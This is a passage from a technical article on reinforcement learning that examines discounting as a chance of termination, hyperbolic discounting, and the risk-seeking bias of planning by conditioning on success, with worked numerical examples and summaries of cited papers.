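### The same average but a different spread

The discounted sum, the total over a random lifetime and the single final reward have the same mean, once we divide the chance of success by 1 − γ, but they vary by different amounts from one run to the next. The table gives the mean of each, with the standard deviation in brackets, when γ = 0.9 and every step gives the same reward.

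| What the agent collects | Reward of 1 per step | Reward of 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 10 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Undiscounted total over a random lifetime | 10 (9.49) | 5 (4.74) |
| Ten times the single final reward | 10 (0) | 5 (5) |

With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in every run. The random lifetime has the same mean, but its standard deviation is √γ/(1 − γ), or about 9.5. One run in ten ends after a single reward, and the median run collects 7. With a reward of 0.5, the single final reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so ten times that reward is either 0 or 10.

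Toussaint and colleagues mention a related difference. Rewards at neighbouring steps of the original problem are strongly correlated, but the mixture loses this correlation because each reward belongs to a separate copy. They rightly say that this does not affect the optimal policy, since the expected sum of rewards depends only on the expectation of each reward.

Replacing a discount with a chance of termination keeps the ranking of policies by expected return, but it may change a ranking that depends on risk. For example, an agent that needs a total of at least 8 units is certain to get them if the total is the discounted sum, but has only a 48% chance if the total is what it collects over a random lifetime.

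### Constant, variable and uncertain hazards

The hazard is the chance that the process stops at a step, given that it has reached that step. A constant hazard of 1 − γ gives exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor, γ.

The average lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which explains why values are so sensitive to γ when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%. The same change raises the average lifetime from 100 steps to about 111.

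If the hazard depends on the state and action, so does the discount. The chance of reaching step t is then the product of the survival probabilities at the earlier steps, γ(s₀, a₀) × γ(s₁, a₁) × … × γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). For example, a bus with a worn engine might be more likely to break down permanently, which would give the manager another reason to replace the engine. Because the agent can influence this discount, it no longer represents pure impatience. Reinforcement learning researchers still study state-dependent discounting, as in *AdaGamma* (2026).

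Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, let the agent infer the discount. Their agent must reach a given goal state at an unknown time, so the process ends in success instead of death. At each step, the inferred probability that the goal still lies ahead multiplies the value of the future, just as γ does. They derive its best value as

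σ(Λ + log-odds of the prior probability)

where σ is the logistic sigmoid and Λ measures how much better it looks to continue than to reach the goal at the next step. With a prior probability of 0.9, Λ = 1 raises the discount factor to 0.96 and Λ = −1 lowers it to 0.77. If the agent keeps a geometric prior over the end time instead of adjusting it, the ordinary fixed discount returns.

A third possibility is that the hazard is constant but unknown. In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that this can produce hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. If the hazard λ, now a rate in continuous time, has an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving until time t is the average of exp(−λt), which is 1/(1 + kt).

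A version in discrete steps is easier to check. If the agent thinks that every survival probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, its chance of reaching step t is

∫ γ^t dγ = 1/(t + 1)

The chance of reaching step 1 is 50%, the same as with a known γ of 0.5. But the chance of reaching step 10 is 9.1%, compared with 0.1% for the known γ. An episode is likely to reach distant steps only if the hazard is low, so low hazards account for most of the average at long delays.

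Suppose this agent can have 5 units at one step or 8 units at the next. If the choice is between steps 0 and 1, the 8 units are worth 8/2 = 4, so it takes the 5. If the choice is between steps 9 and 10, the values are 5/10 = 0.50 and 8/11 = 0.73, so it plans to wait. With exponential discounting, the choice depends only on whether 8γ exceeds 5, so it would be the same in both cases.

When step 9 arrives, the agent keeps to its plan if it learns from having survived. Surviving nine steps raises its estimate of the survival probability from 1/2 to 10/11, so the 8 units are worth 7.3 and it still waits for them. An agent that went back to its first estimate would take the 5. The survival interpretation therefore explains hyperbolic discounting as seen from the start, but not an agent that regularly changes its mind as rewards come closer.

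### Which axioms lead to a discount factor?

Are there reasonable time preferences that no hazard can reproduce? Pitis starts from preferences and asks what form of discounting follows. His first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to lotteries over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy. The other three concern time:

- An agent doesn't care about differences between policies in situations that never arise.
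- Its ranking of plans for what follows an action is the same just before the action as just after it (dynamic consistency).
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first forever, as n grows.

From these he derives

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

where Π is the policy followed after the first action. The proof uses the same uniqueness result as the linear encoding. By dynamic consistency, the utilities before and after an action rank all continuations alike, so one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. The intercept of that transformation is the reward and the slope is the discount factor. Nothing in the argument makes the slope the same in every state.

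Pitis illustrates this with a walker who walks forever along a cliff with low, middle and high paths, and who can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The following values for plans that switch paths, chosen here for easy arithmetic, conflict with a fixed discount. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. From the high path, descending at once is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60.

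With a fixed γ, the reward for one step must be 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The high path's reward is smaller for every γ below 1, so staying on the high path forever must be worse than staying on the middle path forever. But the walker prefers staying on the high path, valuing it at 50 and the middle path at 0.

State-dependent discounts resolve the conflict. All the values for staying and waiting fit if the middle path has a reward of 0 and a survival probability of 0.875, and the high path has a reward of 25 and a survival probability of 0.5. A fixed γ can still reproduce the best plan. Pitis proves that for any γ of at least 0 and below 1, exactly one reward function gives the true optimal values, both for each state and for each first action. But a fixed discount may not preserve the ranking of inferior plans, which matters if an agent never finds the best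 one.

The axioms also allow Γ to exceed 1 at some steps. For example, if Γ alternates between 1.5 and 0.5, the value of the future shrinks by a quarter every two steps, so the future is still discounted in the long run. But a probability can't be 1.5, so Γ can't be interpreted here as the probability of surviving each step.

Some earlier economists derived an upper limit of 1 by assuming that every conceivable sequence has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If Γ were above 1, repeating the same step before a given future would multiply differences in utility without limit. Pitis replies that many such sequences are impossible, and that it makes no sense to ask a chess player to evaluate opening with the same pawn move repeatedly.

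Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach nearly the same recursion with a limit of 1. They add one axiom to the standard four. Take any two futures A and B and a transition t, meaning one observation and one action. The agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

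This means that putting t in front of both futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). When γ(t) = 1, each lottery is a fair coin toss, and the agent doesn't care which of the two futures t delays. The five axioms hold if and only if utility has the form r(t) + γ(t) × (utility of the rest), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Bowling and colleagues limit γ(t) to values from 0 to 1, so for all the preferences in their theorem it can be read as the probability that the episode continues. The upper limit of 1 is a separate assumption. They show that if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, their axiom reduces to an older one, under which adding the same first transition to two futures leaves their order unchanged. Hyperbolic discounting fits their form only if the agent's observations include the time. In the discrete example, γ would then be 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second,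 3/4 at the third and so on.

### Tasks that really end early

Many tasks have a real ending as well as the imaginary one that a discount adds. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) works out how the two interact. In the paper, agents play games in which each has a goal, such as reaching a target without ever colliding. An agent's only reward comes when the episode ends, and it is 1 if the agent met its goal and 0 otherwise.

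If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the discounted return of a policy is γ^H times its probability of success. The factor is the same for all policies, so discounting leaves the ranking unchanged. But designers often stop an episode as soon as the agent succeeds or fails beyond recovery. If it stops at a random time T, the discounted return is

E[γ^T × 1(success)]

which gives more weight to earlier successes. This is also the probability that the agent succeeds and survives an additional hazard of 1 − γ per step until then. A faster policy is exposed to that hazard for less time.

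For example, suppose a risky route takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.90, while a safe route takes 50 steps and succeeds with probability 0.95. At γ = 0.99, the risky route scores 0.81 and the safe one 0.57. The safe route scores higher only when γ is above about 0.9986.

Adalat and colleagues also limit the size of this bias. Since T is at most H, γ^T lies between γ^H and 1, so

γ^H × P(success) ≤ discounted return ≤ P(success)

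The discounted return therefore falls short of the probability of success by at most 1 − γ^H. To keep the shortfall within ξ for every policy, it is enough that

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

To keep the shortfall within ξ = 0.05 over H = 100 steps, γ must be at least about 0.9995. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall can be as large as 0.63.

A small bias can still reverse a close ranking. At γ = 0.9995, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.96 after 90 steps scores 0.918, and one that succeeds with probability 0.94 after 5 steps scores 0.938. The bound guarantees the correct order only when the success probabilities differ by more than ξ. When the designer cares only about whether the agent succeeds, Adalat and colleagues recommend setting γ to 1. This is safe here because every episode ends within H steps, so the return stays finite.

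## What changes when the agent conditions on success?

Discounting gives the same expected return as a constant chance of termination. But an agent that conditions on success ranks options by log E[exp(return)] instead, so we have to work out its attitude to risk and its treatment of delay separately.

### A preference for gambles

Set α = 1, and let m(s, a) be the probability that this step and all later steps are optimal, given state s and action a. Success from here on requires success now and success from the next state, so

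m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

Now define Q(s, a) = log m(s, a) and V(s) = log m(s). Taking logarithms gives the recursion stated earlier:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

This is a backup, a formula that computes an action's value from the values of the states that may follow it. Levine calls this one peculiar because one very good next state can dominate the average even when the likely next states are terrible.

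For example, suppose a gamble leads to 0 or −10 with equal chance. Its mean is −5, but its score is

log(0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−10)) = −0.69

so the agent prefers it to a sure −1. Changing the −10 to −1,000 leaves the score at −0.69. In general, an outcome worth v with probability p guarantees a score of at least v + log p. A 1% chance of 0 is therefore worth at least −4.61, and the agent prefers it to a sure −5 however bad the other 99% is.

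A higher temperature reduces this effect. The score is α log E[exp(V/α)], which is −3.80 for the original gamble at α = 10, so the agent prefers the sure −1. The preference switches at α of about 1.4. At high temperatures the score is close to the mean plus 1/(2α) times the variance, so the agent favors variance.

Economists and control theorists call this quantity the entropic risk measure, but mostly use it with the opposite sign. For instance, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) scores a random amount X by −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], which is risk-averse for positive β and risk-seeking for negative β. Conditioning on success corresponds to β = −1/α, so it is risk-seeking at every temperature α.

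### Choosing the odds

Conditioning on success shifts beliefs about chance events, as it did for the engine's wear. The probability of each next state becomes

p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′) / E[exp V]

In the gamble, the chance of −10 falls from 50% to about 0.005%. A standard identity connects these tilted odds to the score:

log E_p[exp V] = max over q of { E_q[V] − KL(q ‖ p) }

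The best q is the posterior above. The score is therefore the most an agent could achieve if it could choose the odds q, minus a penalty equal to their KL divergence from the true odds p. Almost eliminating one side of a fair coin incurs a penalty of about log 2, or 0.69, which accounts for nearly all of the gamble's score.

Levine attributes risk-seeking to this control over the dynamics. He warns that real agents don't have it and that the resulting policies can be disastrous.

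Levine's repair, the variational objective with fixed dynamics, forces q to equal p. The penalty is then zero, which leaves E_p[V] = −5, so the agent takes the sure −1. Levine admits the repair is a bit unsatisfying, since it abandons the exact posterior that made the framework convenient.

### Which kind of inference plans well?

Fixing the dynamics deals with risk, but planners that use inference can also go wrong in other ways. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compare several kinds of inference:

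- MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single most probable combination of actions and events.
- Marginal MAP inference finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over events.
- Marginal inference averages over actions as well as events.
- Planning inference, their own addition, finds the best policy, in which each action can depend on the state reached so far.

The table applies their definitions to four small problems at λ = 1, with a uniform prior over actions for marginal inference.

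| Problem | MAP | Marginal | Marginal MAP | Planning | Best expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely events, all worth 0 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose between 0 and −10 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| See a coin, then name the side: 0 if right, −10 if wrong | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for 0 or −10 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −5 |

MAP inference undervalues the first problem because it counts only one of the ten events. Marginal inference undervalues the second because it assumes that the agent might choose −10. Marginal MAP inference undervalues the third, the coin-naming problem, because it has to fix the answer before the agent sees the coin. A planner using any of these three methods would take a sure −0.5 over the coin-naming problem, even though the agent could be sure of getting 0 there.

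Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that planning inference never scores lower than marginal MAP inference, which never scores lower than the other two. If the dynamics are deterministic, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference agree.

They tested these differences on 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the end. Planning inference is too slow for large problems, so they also tested an approximation called value belief propagation. When the dynamics were very random, the approximation chose better actions than the other methods, even when those were computed exactly. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP inference did better, because the approximation's error mattered more than the choice of inference.

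In another test, an agent could give up some reward to make its environment more predictable. Value belief propagation could react to events, so it didn't make this trade and earned a reward of 1. A planner based on marginal MAP inference made the trade and earned 0.33. On tasks from a 2011 planning competition, the new methods were competitive in four nearly deterministic domains and clearly better than the marginal MAP planner in the two noisier ones.

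These successes don't show that conditioning on success handles risk well. Planning inference still scores the last problem in the table at −0.69, because it maximises log E[exp(return)] exactly. With an all-or-nothing reward, this score and expected return always rank policies the same way, since both depend only on the chance of getting the reward. In the competition tasks, the researchers set λ close to zero, which makes the score nearly equal to expected return.

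### Averaging before exponentiating

Tolpin avoids risk-seeking without using optimality variables. He gives each deterministic policy a probability proportional to exp(expected return), so he averages returns over chance before exponentiating.

Tolpin's first example is a choice between two actions, where action i gives a reward of 1 with probability rᵢ and 0 otherwise. His method gives action i a weight of exp(rᵢ), whereas conditioning on success gives it a weight of rᵢ × e + (1 − rᵢ). With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent chooses the first action 69.0% of the time under his method and 68.5% under conditioning. The order of the actions is the same because both weights rise with rᵢ, but it can differ if one action is safer than the other. Given a sure reward of 0.55 and an even chance of 1 or 0, the agent takes the sure reward 51% of the time under Tolpin's method and 48% under conditioning.

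Tolpin's method agrees with the variational objective in the one-step problem, but they differ in his second example. One action ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and returns to the same state half the time. The agent chooses the rewarding action with probability 0.73 under Tolpin's method and 0.55 under the variational objective. A policy drawn by Tolpin's method makes the same choice every time the state recurs. Under the variational objective, the agent draws a new action on each visit and receives another entropy bonus, so the second action is worth 0.80 even though it gives no reward itself.

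In a grid-world experiment, Tolpin shows that the algorithm used to approximate a posterior can reintroduce risk-seeking. His algorithm simulates several candidate policies at once and copies those that do well. In a slippery grid with a goal worth 5 next to a swamp worth −5, the sensible first move is away from both. When all candidates faced the same random slips, the algorithm mostly chose that move. When each candidate had its own slips, it often took the short, dangerous route, probably because it copied lucky candidates, which is a form of conditioning on luck.

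### Several rules called discounting

Levine omits the discount factor γ from his derivations but writes that "it can be inserted trivially in all cases" by modifying the backups, both exact and variational. He is right about the variational backup, because multiplying the expected next value by γ has the same effect as his zero-reward absorbing state, as long as the absorbing state adds no entropy bonuses.

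For the exact backup, the answer depends on where we put γ. With r = 0, there are at least four possibilities:

- The recursive rule multiplies the whole future term by γ, giving γ log E[exp V].
- Todorov's rule multiplies the next value by γ before exponentiating, giving log E[exp(γV)].
- The termination rule sends the process to the zero-reward absorbing state, giving log(γE[exp V] + 1 − γ).
- The death-as-failure rule multiplies the transition probabilities by γ and counts an early end as a failure, giving log γ + log E[exp V].

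Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also say that a discount is trivial to include, but they would do it by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. Conditioning on success then ranks policies by the exponential of the discounted sum of rewards, which is a fifth rule.

The table compares them at γ = 0.9. All the reward comes at the delay shown, and every other step pays 0.

| Rule | Sure −2 at the next step | 0 or −2 at even odds, next step | 0 or −2 at even odds, two steps ahead |
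|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −1.80 | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| Recursive | −1.80 | −0.51 | −0.46 |
| Todorov | −1.80 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| Exponential of the discounted sum | −1.80 | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| Termination | −1.51 | −0.49 | −0.43 |
| Death as failure | −2.11 | −0.67 | −0.78 |

The differences are large enough to change decisions. An agent choosing between a sure −0.52 now and the gamble at the next step would take the gamble under the recursive and termination rules and the sure loss under all the others.

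The second rule comes from Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, where the optimism is justified because the controller does choose the probabilities of the next states. Its control cost is the KL divergence of those probabilities from the system's passive behaviour. Without discounting, exp(V) satisfies a linear equation, which is easy to solve. Discounting raises exp(V) at the next state to the power γ, which makes the equation nonlinear.

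The earlier identity shows how Todorov's rule differs from the recursive one:

- recursive: γ × max over q of { E_q[V] − KL(q ‖ p) }
- Todorov: max over q of { γE_q[V] − KL(q ‖ p) }

The recursive rule discounts both the future value and the penalty for changing the odds. Todorov's rule discounts only the future value, because the penalty applies immediately. Changing the odds is therefore less worthwhile under Todorov's rule. Tilting lowers the chance of −2 from its true value of 50% to 14% under Todorov's rule and to 12% under the recursive rule.

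### When an early end counts as success

Under the termination rule, every step after the episode ends counts as optimal with certainty, because a step in the absorbing state has a reward of 0 and exp(0) = 1. A penalty at the next step, however large, therefore has a value of at least log(1 − γ), which is −2.30 at γ = 0.9. The agent would accept a certain loss of 1,000 at the next step to avoid a loss of 3 now, because, given success, it is almost sure that the episode will end first.

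The same thing happens with small, steady costs. Suppose an agent can pay 5 now and stop, or pay 1 at every step until the process ends. The discounted sum of the steady costs is 10 in every run, so paying 5 is better. But under the termination rule, the steady costs score −2.90, so the agent chooses them. Conditioning on success reduces the average lifetime from 10 steps to 1.5.

If we count death as failure, discounting may disappear. When every run must last T steps, each trajectory's probability includes the same power of γ, which cancels from the posterior. A penalty at step 50 therefore counts as much as the same penalty at step 1. When lengths vary, each extra step adds log γ to the trajectory's log-probability (−0.105 for γ = 0.9), which is like subtracting a constant from every reward.

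Making the agent risk-averse doesn't fix the termination interpretation. At α = 1, it would score a steady cost of 1 per step as −log E[exp(lifetime)]. Each further step multiplies the exponential by 2.72 and the chance of surviving by 0.9. Their product keeps growing, so the average is infinite and the score is −∞. A cost of 2 per step also scores −∞, although the discounted sums are −10 and −20. With this α, the score is finite only for costs below about 0.105 per step.

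A random ending can still be a good model of a task that really does end at random. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, study undiscounted total reward in processes that eventually end. They show that a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step, is optimal under the entropic risk measure and entropic value at risk, whereas most discounted risk-averse models require complicated policies that depend on the past. They suggest that total reward may be the better criterion for many risk-averse problems. So under risk aversion, replacing a discount with termination changes the problem, even if the new problem is easier to solve.

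### A best policy that changes with time

The exponential of the discounted sum has an obvious meaning, but it creates a different difficulty. Its backup needs a risk parameter λ, which starts at 1/α:

V(s, λ) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/λ) log E[exp(λγV(s′, γλ))] }

The next state's value uses γλ instead of λ, so the agent becomes closer to risk-neutral with each step. The best action in a given state may therefore depend on how many steps have passed.

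Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, work through an example that Jaquette published in 1976. The agent is risk-averse, so it maximises −log E[exp(−discounted return)], the opposite attitude to conditioning on success. The discount factor is 1/2, and the agent chooses between two gambles every second period:

- F pays 0 or 8 in the next period, with equal chance. After discounting, that is 0 or 4, with a mean of 2.
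- G pays 1 immediately and has a 10% chance of paying 8 in the next period. After discounting, that is 1 or 5, with a mean of 1.4.

A risk-neutral agent always chooses F. For the risk-averse agent, the first choice counts at full weight, the second at 1/4, the third at 1/16 and so on. At full weight, F is worth a sure 0.68 and G a sure 1.10, so the agent chooses G. At a weight of 1/4, the amounts at stake are smaller, so risk matters less. In that period's money, F is then worth 1.52 and G 1.26. The best policy is therefore to choose G once and F from then on.

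The agent might not carry out this plan. If it replans two periods later, the next choice has full weight again, so it chooses G again and keeps postponing F. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) also shows that the best choice under a discounted entropic measure can change just because time has passed. This happens because the measure combines discounting with the exponential. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that without discounting, a policy that is optimal for the whole problem is also optimal for every remaining part of it.

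One remedy is to store the remaining discount weight as part of the state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that a fixed rule is then optimal, because the agent at period 2 knows its stakes are discounted to a quarter. The recursive rule avoids the problem by keeping λ the same at every step. In Jaquette's example it always chooses G, with a value of 1.40, compared with 0.46 for always choosing F. It applies full risk aversion to the prize of 8 before discounting it, so F never becomes attractive.

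With the sign that conditioning on success implies, the agent seeks risk at first and later becomes cautious. Suppose each period offers a choice between a sure −1 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and −3, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The gamble's mean is −1.5, so a risk-neutral agent never takes it. Under the exponential of the discounted sum, the agent gambles in the first seven periods and takes the sure −1 from then on. It gambles forever if it follows the recursive rule, or if it uses the exponential of the discounted sum but plans afresh in every period.

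Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, prove that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy makes such a switch after a finite number of steps and is stationary from then on. This holds for any discount factor below 1 and either attitude to risk. Jaquette had already stated this result, but they found steps in his proof hard to verify and wrote a new one. They also prove that if λ is close enough to zero, a stationary policy is optimal from the start. In the example with the sure −1, this happens once α exceeds about 2.1, and the agent then never gambles. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that with infinitely many states, the optimal policy may never become stationary.

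### Learning under the recursive rule

Most learning algorithms look for one stationary policy, so the recursive rule suits them better. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the first versions of Q-learning for this rule. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from observed transitions, without a model of the environment. The recursive rule makes this harder because it takes the logarithm of an expectation, and the logarithm of one sampled value is a biased estimate of that. One of the paper's algorithms keeps a separate, faster-moving estimate of the expectation. The other learns the exponential of the value directly and takes the logarithm at the end.

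The paper illustrates the recursive rule with an agent that can wait, for a reward of 0, or take an action with a reward of 1. The action has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state where the reward is −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent values the action at 0.92 and takes it. A risk-averse agent with a risk parameter of 0.1 values it at −47.59 and waits.

Conditioning on success reverses the sign, which gives the action a value of 9.10 at α = 10. Without the trap, the action would be worth exactly 10, so the risk-seeking agent almost ignores a disaster worth −100.

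A theorem in Thoppe and colleagues' paper equates the recursive rule with the exponential of the discounted sum for stationary policies. This can't be true in general, because the average of a γth power is not the γth power of the average. The two rules give different scores (−0.46 and −0.51) in the last column of the discounting table. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first paper, treats the recursive rule as a substitute that can rank stationary policies differently.

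If rewards are never negative and every stationary policy is sure to reach an absorbing state, the best scores under the two rules differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K is an upper bound on the average time to absorption. These scores are expected exponentials between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only when K is small compared with 1/(1 − γ). With K = 20, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.99 but 2 at γ = 0.9.

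Naskar and colleagues also prove that the error of both algorithms shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n updates. They tested the algorithms on a slippery grid beside a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning favoured the short route along the edge. With a risk parameter of 0.0001, the algorithm that learns exponentials directly produced much the same behaviour, and with a parameter of 10, agents trained with either algorithm preferred routes farther from the cliff. The experiments show that the recursive rule can be learned, but they cover only risk-averse agents, and conditioning on success would need the risk-seeking version.

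## When does adding a constant change the choice?

Subtracting a constant c from every reward does not change the choice when all episodes have the same number of steps, because every trajectory's total reward falls by the same amount. If episodes differ in length, the totals for longer ones fall by more.

Suppose an agent can stay, which gives a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, or leave, which gives a reward of 2 once and ends the episode. Staying is better. But the exponential encoding requires rewards of at most 0, so we have to subtract at least 2 from every reward.

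| Treatment of the rewards | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 |
| Subtract 2 from every reward | −10 | 0 |
| Also charge the end state 2 for each missing step | −10 | −18 |

Subtracting 2 from the reward at each step makes leaving better, because the agent that leaves avoids nine of those subtractions. If the end state also gives a reward of −2 at each of those nine steps, both trajectories last ten steps and the gap returns to its original 8.

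If an episode lasts N steps, the subtraction changes a policy's expected return to

E[return] − c × E[N]

A longer policy is therefore no longer preferred once c times the difference in expected length exceeds the original gap. Here the gap is 8 and the difference is 9 steps, so any c above 0.89 reverses the choice. The exponential encoding requires a c above this threshold, so every c it allows reverses the choice.

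Adding a constant to each step's reward can change preferences because it adds more to longer outcomes. This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that adding a constant to a utility function preserves preferences, since they add the constant only once to the utility of each complete outcome.

The linear encoding can fail in the same way if the modeller forgets the end state when looking for the lowest reward. Suppose the final step T is drawn uniformly from the ten steps. With a floor of 0, the reward in the end state, staying succeeds with probability 0.5 and leaving with probability 0.1, which is the correct ratio of 10 to 2. If the modeller instead uses a floor of 1, the lowest reward while the episode is running, and counts steps after the end as failures, staying never succeeds and leaving still succeeds with probability 0.1.

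Adding a constant can change the choice even when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, if that reward is discounted. The risky route described earlier succeeds with probability 0.90 after 10 steps, and the safe route succeeds with probability 0.95 after 50. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the risky route scores 0.81 and the safe route 0.57 at γ = 0.99. Subtracting the maximum reward makes success worth 0 and failure worth −1. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the risky route now scores −0.09 and the safe route −0.03, so the safe route is preferred. The choice changes because discounting favours early success in the first version and late failure in the second. With γ = 1, as Adalat and colleagues recommend when only success matters, both versions favour the safe route by 0.05.

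### The value of the end state

An end state usually has a reward of 0, often because the software stops adding rewards. Subtracting a positive constant from all the other rewards makes ending more attractive, and adding a positive constant makes it less attractive.

Research on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning, shows how to correct for this with discounting. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The intermediate terms cancel, so after n steps the extra rewards have a discounted sum of

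γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ < 1 is the discount factor. If Φ equals c/(1 − γ) everywhere, this extra reward is exactly −c, so subtracting a constant is a special case of shaping. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards sum to γⁿc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ). In a task that never ends, the first term vanishes as n grows and the second is the same for every policy, so subtracting the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

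In a task that does end, the first term remains, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies it as the term that can change the optimal policy. When Φ is constant, this term depends only on the length of the episode. The usual remedy, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives, is to set Φ to 0 at every absorbing end state. The last step then loses c/(1 − γ) instead of c, which equals the discounted total of losing c on that step and on every later step if the episode had never ended.

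For example, at γ = 0.9 staying is worth 6.51 and leaving is worth 2. Subtracting 2 from each reward changes these values to −6.51 and 0, so leaving becomes the better choice. If we subtract 20 instead of 2 from the last reward of each option, the values become −13.49 and −18, and staying is again better by 4.51.

### An ending the agent cannot influence

Now suppose each step has probability 1 − γ of being the last, whatever the agent does. Episodes then have the same expected length, 1/(1 − γ), under every policy, so subtracting c from each reward lowers every policy's expected return by c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, the reduction is 20. The ranking of policies by expected return therefore stays the same. So does their ranking by the variational objective with fixed dynamics, because the subtraction doesn't change the entropy term.

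Conditioning on success is different. Take two plans of at most two steps. Plan A pays −1 and then 0, and plan B pays 0 and then −2. With γ = 0.9, there is a 10% chance that the episode ends after the first step and moves to an end state with a reward of 0. At α = 1 the scores are

A: −1 + log(0.9 × exp(0) + 0.1 × exp(0)) = −1.00

B: 0 + log(0.9 × exp(−2) + 0.1 × exp(0)) = −1.51

Next, subtract 2 from every reward but leave the end state at 0:

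A: −3 + log(0.9 × exp(−2) + 0.1 × exp(0)) = −4.51

B: −2 + log(0.9 × exp(−4) + 0.1 × exp(0)) = −4.15

Plan B now wins, although its expected return is still 0.8 lower than plan A's.

The choice changes because the term 0.1 × exp(0) still counts an early end as certain success after the other rewards have fallen. The subtraction raises the probability that plan B ended early, given success, from 45% to 86%. The agent therefore mostly ignores the second step, which favors plan B because its first step is better. The choice reverses once c exceeds about 1.2.

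If the end state also gives a reward of −2 for the missing step, the scores are −5.00 and −5.51, and plan A is better by the original margin.

Levine calls rewards with the maximum subtracted "exactly equivalent" to the originals, and he models discounting as a jump to an absorbing state with a reward of zero. Each step is reasonable alone, but together they can change the choice of an agent that conditions on success. Of the five ways to discount compared in the previous section, only the termination rule has this problem when the horizon is fixed. In the other four, the constant comes out of the logarithm as the same amount for every plan.

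Subtracting the constant for the steps missing after an episode ends requires a maximum episode length. Without one, the end state would have to give a reward of −2 at every step forever, and no episode that ended could succeed. Levine's alternative is to subtract nothing. Because the method only conditions on "yes", exp(r) can serve as an unnormalised weight, which may exceed 1. The end state then keeps its original value relative to the other rewards. This works only if the average weight is finite. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the average is infinite, as it was for the risk-averse agent with steady costs.

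### A constant as the price of survival

When the agent can influence its chance of survival, the effect of a constant has a simple formula. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train agents to respect limits. At each step they measure how far the agent exceeds limits such as a maximum joint torque, and set the probability of continuing to

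g(s, a) = exp(−λ × total violation)

The episode always continues after an action with no violation, and a larger λ penalizes violations more. The episode ends only in the objective, while the simulation keeps running. The method multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by g, so later rewards count for less.

Let T be a random step with the familiar prior γ^T(1 − γ), and call the agent alive at T if the process has survived every step up to and including T. The score of a policy is the expected reward at T, counted only if the agent is alive. Adding c to every reward gives

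E[(r_T + c) × 1(alive at T)] = E[r_T × 1(alive at T)] + c × P(alive at T)

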